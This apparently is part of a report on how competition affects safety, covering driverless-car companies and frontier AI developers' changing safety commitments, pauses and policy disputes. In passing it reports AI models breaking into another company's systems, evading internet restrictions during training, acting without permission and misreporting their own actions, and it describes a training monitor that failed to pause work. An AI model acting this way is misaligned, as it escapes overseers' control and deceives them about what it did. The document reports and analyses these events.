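Neither study measured competition directly. Together they suggest that airlines are tempted to economise on safety even when customers want it, but the risks in this industry are tiny. A passenger who took one domestic flight every day would on average fly for 36,000 years before dying in a crash. Airlines also have to meet federal safety standards whatever their finances, so these results show how financial pressure affects safety when a regulator forbids the worst shortcuts.

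### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars are a closer comparison to frontier AI. A few companies spent billions of dollars racing to develop a potentially dangerous technology, and some were more careful than others. Uber, Cruise and Waymo put driverless or partly supervised cars on public roads, but only Waymo still runs its own driverless taxi service.

Uber started its self-driving programme in 2015, six years after Google began the project that became Waymo. Its leaders feared that a rival with no drivers to pay could destroy their taxi business. In December 2016, California cancelled the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. In late 2017, Uber cut the number of people supervising each car from two to one.

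On 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the person supervising the car had been looking at a phone. They also found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not recognise her as a pedestrian, partly because it did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. The investigators criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight.

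Uber stopped its road tests for nine months, then resumed them with two people in each car and the emergency braking switched on. Prosecutors did not charge the company. In 2019, after the death, investors still put another \$1 billion into its driverless unit. Uber traded the unit to another developer, Aurora, for shares in December 2020, when the pandemic had cut its income from rides and it was trying to stop losing money. Uber has since offered rides in Waymo's cars, so it can still profit from the technology even though its own programme failed.

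Cruise, owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman there, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

When Cruise's staff met regulators, they played a video of the crash but did not point out the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have stopped some officials from seeing it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, saying that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise then stopped its driverless service everywhere. It later admitted giving a false report to federal investigators.

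The state and federal penalties came to only about \$2.1 million, compared with the more than \$10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing its permits and the public's trust hurt Cruise far more. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, saying that expanding it would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market.

Waymo's record is better, though not perfect. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that Waymo's cars had been in 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The analysis compares Waymo with human drivers, not with Cruise or Uber.

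On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway trips nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. It did not yet have a fix for one of the two faults, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

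### Why Waymo survived

Waymo took eleven years from the start of the project to open a fully driverless service to the public, and the two companies with the worst known failures both left the field. This might suggest that caution won, which would be selection against carelessness, as in the earlier example where an accident disqualified Elm and Ash won.

But Waymo also had more money, because its parent company, Alphabet, could pay for years of testing out of Google's profits. Argo AI, another developer, had no crash comparable to Uber's or Cruise's, but it closed in 2022 when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. Without a wealthy and patient owner, a careful company might not have lasted long enough to benefit from its rivals' accidents.

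Waymo's technology was also better. Before the death in Tempe, Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles before a person had to take over, while Waymo reported an average of about 5,600 miles in California. The roads and the ways of counting differed, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. A car that drives better is safer even if its maker is no more scrupulous than anyone else, so Waymo's good record is partly evidence of skill and a long head start. Its lead also meant that it had less need to take risks to catch up.

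Regulators took away Cruise's permits while Waymo kept operating in the same city. Serious accidents do not always force a company to stop operating, however. Tesla's driver-assistance system has been involved in several deaths. The company recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers, and in August 2025 a Florida jury ordered it to pay about \$243 million over one death. Tesla stayed in business and launched its own taxi service in 2025. It had income from selling cars, and it told drivers that they were responsible for watching the road, which made it easier to put much of the blame on them.

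With so few companies, nobody can separate these causes reliably. Money and technology seem to have been necessary for Waymo's success, while the permit system largely determined when Cruise fell. Caution probably helped Waymo avoid a similar failure, but Argo's closure shows that caution was not enough. The cases still clearly show that the least careful competitor does not always win, but they give little support to the idea that a market will reward caution without a regulator.

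### Rare, delayed and shared harms

The woman the Cruise car dragged was not a customer, so Cruise would not have lost her business by injuring her. But California took away Cruise's permits, so the company still suffered for her injury. Licensing can in this way make a company bear a loss when it harms a stranger.

New York's garages also had licences, but nobody present at a fraudulent test had a reason to report it. Cruise's accident left a victim, a video and a car whose owner was easy to identify. Regulators could act even earlier on Waymo's freeway errors, because a car driving into a closed road is an obvious warning. Some dangerous behaviour by AI models might be as easy to spot. But if a model gave someone useful help with a biological weapon, there might be no sign of it until people fell ill, and perhaps not even then.

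Rare disasters are also difficult to learn from. American drivers have roughly 1.25 fatal accidents for every 100 million miles, so they would have three or four over the distance that Waymo analysed. That distance is long enough to compare injuries but too short to compare deaths precisely. The problem is much worse for catastrophes that have never happened. A developer with a 1 percent chance of causing one each year would have a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. In that case, customers, investors and insurers could not distinguish its record from that of a developer that posed no danger.

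Delay also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Someone who develops asthma after years of breathing polluted air can't trace it to one garage, which may have closed by then.

Liability works poorly for very large harms, even if a court can identify who was responsible. Suppose a company worth \$100 billion can gain \$2 billion by skipping a test, but skipping it creates a 1 percent chance of an accident costing the world \$10 trillion. The expected harm is \$100 billion. But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most \$1 billion, and it gains by skipping the test. Among the airlines Rose studied, owners had little to lose only when the business was already in trouble. When the possible damage is this large, even the owners of a healthy company have little to lose compared with the harm they could cause.

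## AI developers' safety commitments under competition

When the possible damage is far larger than a company could pay for, its caution depends mostly on regulators and its own promises. Since 2023, frontier developers have put many of these promises into safety frameworks, which they have revised several times. Researchers can look for adaptation to competition by comparing the versions and reading the explanations companies often gave for their changes.

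Evidence of restraint by AI developers varies in strength. A chief executive gives up nothing by calling for caution, so such statements are weak evidence. A written commitment is stronger because breaking it would embarrass the company, but the company can rewrite it. Holding back a finished model costs the company money, so it is the best evidence of restraint if outsiders can observe it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

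Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause had an exception for dangerous rivals. Anthropic widened the exception a year later and then dropped the pledge, as GovAI shows by comparing the versions.

| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the safeguards it had called for |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless "bad actor" about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent |
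| 2.0, October 2024 | When another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | When it judges that the benefits justify the risks, unless it has a clear lead or all its close competitors have strong safeguards |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, such as filters that stop its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons, but weakened its promises about future ones. For instance, it now recommends that the whole industry protect models from theft by government-backed hackers, instead of pledging to provide that protection itself. In place of the pledge, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

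Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still contains promises to delay, but only for models that could do, or greatly speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. The policy commits Anthropic to wait if it has such a model and no competitor is close, which is when competitive pressure is weakest. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead.

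If competitors are close, Anthropic promises to match their caution only when all of them have strong safeguards, so a single competitor without them frees it from the promise. If two developers both adopted this rule, each could keep waiting for the other even though both would rather be careful. Anthropic also promises "a significant effort" to match any single competitor that finds a clearly better safeguard at a similar cost, but this does not necessarily include delaying a model in the meantime.

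In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says it "would strongly consider" doing so, which is a statement of intent, not a commitment.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's official explanation for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy was that a company pausing alone would leave the least careful developers in front. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on experience and described it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) as mainly a correction of design flaws. Under the old policy, a model that crossed the higher danger thresholds would have needed protection against government-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build the protection in time without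 something like a pause, which might last for years. Anyone assessing a new model therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that it had not crossed the thresholds.

Karnofsky also came to think that the danger might never become obvious to everyone. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping a novice build a chemical or biological weapon. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in such circumstances might persuade nobody and appear to be raising a false alarm.

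Politics also mattered, because the frameworks were partly meant to give governments rules they could turn into law, and Karnofsky did not expect sufficient regulation, though he said this had been clear for some time. Shortly after the rewrite, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, an event listed in The Next Web's timeline of the company's year, but neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky connected the two.

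The pledge may never have bound Anthropic. Karnofsky wrote that the company had always been free to revise it, and that getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a main goal of such policies. GovAI already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they are right, dropping the pledge changed Anthropic's stated policy more than its likely behavior.

Without rivals, Anthropic could have taken as long as it needed to secure its models and would have had less reason to fudge its assessments. Karnofsky accepts that a slowdown might be a good idea if Anthropic could be sure that everyone else would slow down too. So the design flaw was serious largely because of competition. The lack of regulation mattered for much the same reason, since a law would have bound Anthropic's rivals too.

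Experience better explains some of the smaller changes. In 2024 Anthropic doubled the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its staff to test often instead of thoroughly. A change in 2025 looks more like a response to a deadline. On 14 May, Anthropic dropped the requirement that its new security standard stop its own technically sophisticated employees from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic said that the few employees able to steal a model would not add much to the risk. Karnofsky adds that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

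Critics disagreed about how much the loss of the pledge mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, making it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. He still thought announcing the change in advance was better than breaking the promise quietly. GovAI's researchers were rather negative at first but became more positive, mainly because of the new risk reports. They worried that other companies would use Anthropic's example as an excuse, and thought a company so concerned about its rivals should be pushing harder for regulation.

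Karnofsky's account also contains evidence that a written commitment can change what a company does. He believes that without the policy, Anthropic's models would be easier to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Building the filters that block such help took work from teams across the company, many of which had other priorities, and customers complained when the filters blocked harmless requests. The policy therefore constrained Anthropic, though much less than a pause would have.

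### Rivals in other companies' frameworks

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, adding a clause allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that this will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had no such clause.

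The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as other companies become more careless. Suppose Elm releases a model that will help anyone plan a cyberattack. A similar model from Ash would then give criminals little they did not already have, so Ash could truthfully say it was adding little risk. Cedar could say the same after Ash. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the rival would slow this process, but its standards could still fall as the least careful company lowered its own.

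Google DeepMind took a similar position in February 2025. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them. Meta's framework of the same month refers to rivals less directly. Meta said it would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta could not make it safe. A model that only matched what a competitor already offered might not meet the first condition. xAI's framework of August 2025 relies mainly on numerical limits for its own models, such as answering fewer than one in twenty of a set of forbidden questions.

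Three leading Chinese developers, Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba, had not published frameworks with thresholds of this kind by the end of 2025. Zhipu had promised to publish a framework at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had signed a more general Chinese industry pledge in December 2024.

METR's 2023 proposal for such frameworks, which Karnofsky quotes, recommended an exception of this kind, so the similarity between the American clauses doesn't prove that the companies were reacting to one another. METR feared that without an exception, cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. The exceptions are an example of Dafoe's vicarious selection, because their designers were reacting to an imagined defeat.

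### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The AI Safety Index tracks more companies than GovAI's comparison does. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is an American non-profit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on six subjects, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. They used public information and the companies' survey answers, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

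The South Korean journalist 민 (2026) reported in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* that Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company received an A in any subject.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or abandoned "red lines", the danger levels at which they had said they would stop. It feared that this would pressure other companies to lower their standards too. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) quotes the evaluators as saying the four companies were "moving the goalposts".

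The grades partly measure how much a company discloses. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer the survey, and at least three of them received failing grades. Mistral objected that the method did not suit companies that, like Mistral, let users download and modify their models. The grades reflect promises as well as conduct, so a company that deleted a red line it would never have respected could lose marks without becoming more dangerous.

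The finding about red lines is more solid, because anyone can compare the old and new documents, but it doesn't show why the companies made the changes. The Index also noted that several companies, including Anthropic, had gradually gone back on earlier bans on military use. A company that refuses military work may lose a government contract to one that accepts it, so the pressure here comes from a powerful customer as well as from rivals.

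### Testing time and staff testimony

Changes in developers' conduct are harder to document than changes in the wording of their commitments. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to check new models. The company had tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Eight people familiar with the work said the tests had become less thorough as OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automated tests can do far more in a day than people can, so shorter testing periods don't necessarily mean less careful testing. The claims that tests became less thorough are more worrying, though most came from anonymous sources.

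Some safety reports have also come out late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report after about six weeks. These delays are weaker evidence of cutting corners than shorter tests would be, because a company that tested before the release and wrote up the results later saved little time. But they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company did the tests.

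In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. Fortune later reported that the team never came close to getting that much. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it, but OpenAI broke up the team.

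OpenAI needed computing power to build its next products, so keeping this promise would have put it at some disadvantage in the race. However, Leike complained about OpenAI's focus on products and did not name a rival, and a company without competitors might also prefer products to research with no immediate use. Leike soon joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, which is a reason to treat the testimony with some caution. Current employees have the opposite bias, since many own shares in the company they are describing.

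### Models that companies held back

In early April 2026, six weeks after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic gave its powerful new model, Mythos, only to a handful of trusted organisations because the model could expose security flaws to attackers. Although it later released the model more widely, Anthropic showed more visible restraint under the weaker policy than it had under the pledge.

The companies had new reasons for caution that summer. During an internal test, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and some of Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions on the internet during security tests. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. Anthropic stopped the riskier parts of its own for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took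 unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and the engineers had to meet security targets before returning to their old jobs.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) attributes OpenAI's pause to the break-in, while *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) attributes it to dangers that OpenAI had found in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On either account, OpenAI was reacting to its own models, and so was Anthropic. The pauses came close together, but they don't show that one company's caution spread to the other.

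They did take training time from both companies, but most of what is known about them comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to examine the break-in, and Anthropic arranged for METR to review its own incidents. Such reviews can establish what went wrong without establishing how much work stopped.

Staff also put pressure on the companies. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. The letter's request for a mechanism that would cover everyone reflects the same view of competition as Anthropic's new policy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that companies needed predictable and verifiable limits, not "ad hoc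 decisions to slow down".

Another incident soon tested OpenAI's new precautions. The company had introduced a monitoring system that would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and automatically pause the work if they could not resolve the problem in that time. On 20 September, a model in training got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the alert came after 15 minutes but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, so the system apparently did not pause the work as required. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

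On 28 September OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and telling users what work it had done. In tests it had started tasks without permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It had also misreported its own actions more often than the previous model, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* (2026).

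This is better evidence of restraint than either pause, because OpenAI had announced no such limit on its rivals' behalf and everyone could see that the model was not released. But the decision may have been partly commercial. Businesses don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misleads them about it, so a company with no concern for the public might have withheld the model too.

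The delay was also fairly short. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to reuse the model's base for further training. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so its customers waited two to six weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. OpenAI had not always been so strict. It released GPT-6 Astra, which the UK AI Security Institute found more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

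### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a slowdown was needed because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of badly behaved agents might do once they were more capable. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

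Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it does what it claims.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which exposes a company to scrutiny but does not make it slow down. The second and third steps depend on other companies and governments. Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time without giving up a commercial advantage or America's lead, so his proposal supports the idea that competition was keeping Anthropic from slowing down on its own.

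Altman agreed with the essay and said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators with employee-level access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, but added no commitment. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI.

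OpenAI's promise is an example of a race to the top, but it was easy to copy. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Nolan observed that they now seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes some of these ideas. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and set up a board committee to make sure problems get fixed.

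Because the main American developers all signed the accord, none of them should fall behind the others by paying for audits, provided that everyone complies. That removes one reason to cut back on audits. But the accord is voluntary, and it does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding". Musk described it as companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading only its own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

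Earlier that day, Trump had ruled out limits like those in Amodei's second step, saying that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. The industry was also divided. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down fears of AI escaping control and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

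### What Anthropic did alone

Two months later, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with its outside evaluators. He also described how he thinks a careful company improves its rivals. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to do what it thought right.

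Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback: although a leading company has more influence over others, it also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence isn't worth the added speed if safety standards at the top of the field are still far too low. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much the practice matters to recruits.

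Unlike the first essay, the second included steps that would slow Anthropic down. The company would delay one pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, by six weeks. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei proposed a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated how much difference the waiting periods would make if they lasted throughout the takeoff. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays:

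| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for all | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the group's model, the six-week delay has an effect of only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these estimates are very uncertain.

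If Anthropic carries out both steps, it will therefore have taken on a real but small disadvantage. Its own waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest one it wants the law to require. A company might start with a short trial simply to learn how such a rule works in practice. But the difference is also what one would expect from a developer that is willing to slow down only if its rivals do too.

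## Which AI developers have gained and lost ground

Anthropic has weakened its safety promises, but the AI Safety Index still graded it the most careful of nine developers in July 2026. It has also been gaining customers, investors and technical ground. If competition selected against caution, Anthropic should have been losing these to less careful rivals.

In 2025, OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned \$16.8 billion and OpenAI about \$10 billion. OpenAI's figure is less certain because the company doesn't publish its accounts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* takes that figure from a report by The Information.

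Anthropic had raised \$141 billion by June, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In November it raised a record \$81.3 billion in its initial public offering and another \$26 billion from private investors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). OpenAI raised \$122 billion in a single round in March, according to the aicentral newsletter's *Race to a Trillion*. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google planned to raise \$80 billion for AI. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester and the source of the model rankings below, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in November.

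| Developer | Best model's rank, November 2026 | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Capital | Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First | \$16.8 billion | \$141 billion by June, \$107 billion more in November | C+ |
| OpenAI | Second | About \$10 billion | \$122 billion in March alone | C |
| Google | Lower | AI not reported separately | Google's profits, and a planned \$80 billion | C |
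| Meta | Lower | AI not reported separately | Meta's advertising profits | D+ |
| xAI | Lower | Part of SpaceX | SpaceX's funds | F |
| DeepSeek | Lower | Not published | Started by a Chinese hedge fund | F |

The better-graded companies are also doing better commercially. Customers may be rewarding caution, or commercial success may have improved the grades, since a rich company can afford more safety staff and outside reviews.

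xAI, the American developer with the lowest grade, now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which has become one of Anthropic's suppliers. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. The agreements have since grown to as much as \$120.5 billion by 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. From early 2027 either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so part of Anthropic's computing power depends on a rival's goodwill.

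Anthropic's lead is also recent and may not last. OpenAI's revenue grew 49 percent between the second and third quarters, compared with 45 percent for Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had a poor quarter mainly because customers disliked several of its models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. If customers switch that quickly, a developer that holds back a good model for a few months could lose a lot of business.

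### Doubts about the Anthropic example

Anthropic's constraints may not have held it back much. It never stopped any work because of its pledge to pause, and METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to put off selling shares. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus.

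The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is a more costly form of restraint. Besides starting one training run six weeks late, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Investors may have thought the delay would do the business little harm, or they may have been responding to rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Either way, the delay came too late to explain how Anthropic took the lead.

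Another possibility is that Anthropic succeeded because it relaxed its constraints in time. The headline of City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* presents the February 2026 policy change this way. However, much of Anthropic's rise came earlier. Its annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was \$1.4 billion in March 2025, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. It reached \$9 billion by the end of that year, while the pledge was still in force. By July 2025, Anthropic already had 32 percent of the corporate market and OpenAI 25 percent, in a survey that Jacobs cites in *OpenAI's hype vs Anthropic's strategy*. (The survey came from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic.)

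Anthropic's annualised revenue then more than tripled by early April 2026. Dropping the pledge could hardly have caused this, because the pledge had not been using staff or computing power. Dropping it may have mattered more for fundraising, since investors might have been less willing to supply \$107 billion in November if the company had still been promising to stop at the next danger threshold.

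One company's success is weak evidence that caution is harmless. Suppose five otherwise equal developers compete, and one is more careful than the rest. If caution makes no difference, the careful developer has a 20 percent chance of finishing first. If caution halves its odds against each rival, it still has an 11 percent chance. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely, and then saw the careful developer finish first, should raise the probability that caution is harmless only from 50 to 64 percent.

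A company that was careless about safety might have done just as well as Anthropic with the same customers. Axios attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on businesses, which provide about 80 percent of its revenue. OpenAI, by contrast, has had to pay for the computing power used by some 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, most of whom pay nothing.

Anthropic's example therefore shows that a developer with the best safety record need not fall behind, but it doesn't show that a developer could remain competitive under much stricter constraints. Such constraints may become harder to adopt. By November, Anthropic had committed to spend about \$901 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its costs are fixed. Anthropic has warned that slower growth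 could leave it short of cash, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A long pause would therefore put far more at risk now than when the company was small.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the U.S. military is a better test of a binding constraint, because Anthropic kept the constraint and lost work to a rival that reached an agreement with the military. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to \$200 million and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

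The Defense Department started using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under rules written for government customers. That September, the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop all but two restrictions. The company would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control.

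These limits still allowed a great deal. After news reports linked Claude to an American strike that hit a girls' school in Iran, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a person had made the final decision (Krishan, 2026, *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*).

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop the last two restrictions, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a term the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

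Hegseth issued a formal decision on 3 March. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. By September, the department was close to moving all its classified work to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one of the designations in March and struck it down on 27 August. Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Lin accepted that the military could choose another supplier, but found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it.

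The judge also found the government's security argument inconsistent, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force the company to supply its technology. Officials had also kept discussing whether to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which it had released to only a few organisations.

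The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system would not work when needed, because Anthropic could train its restrictions into Claude. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had written the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that was open about its safety restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

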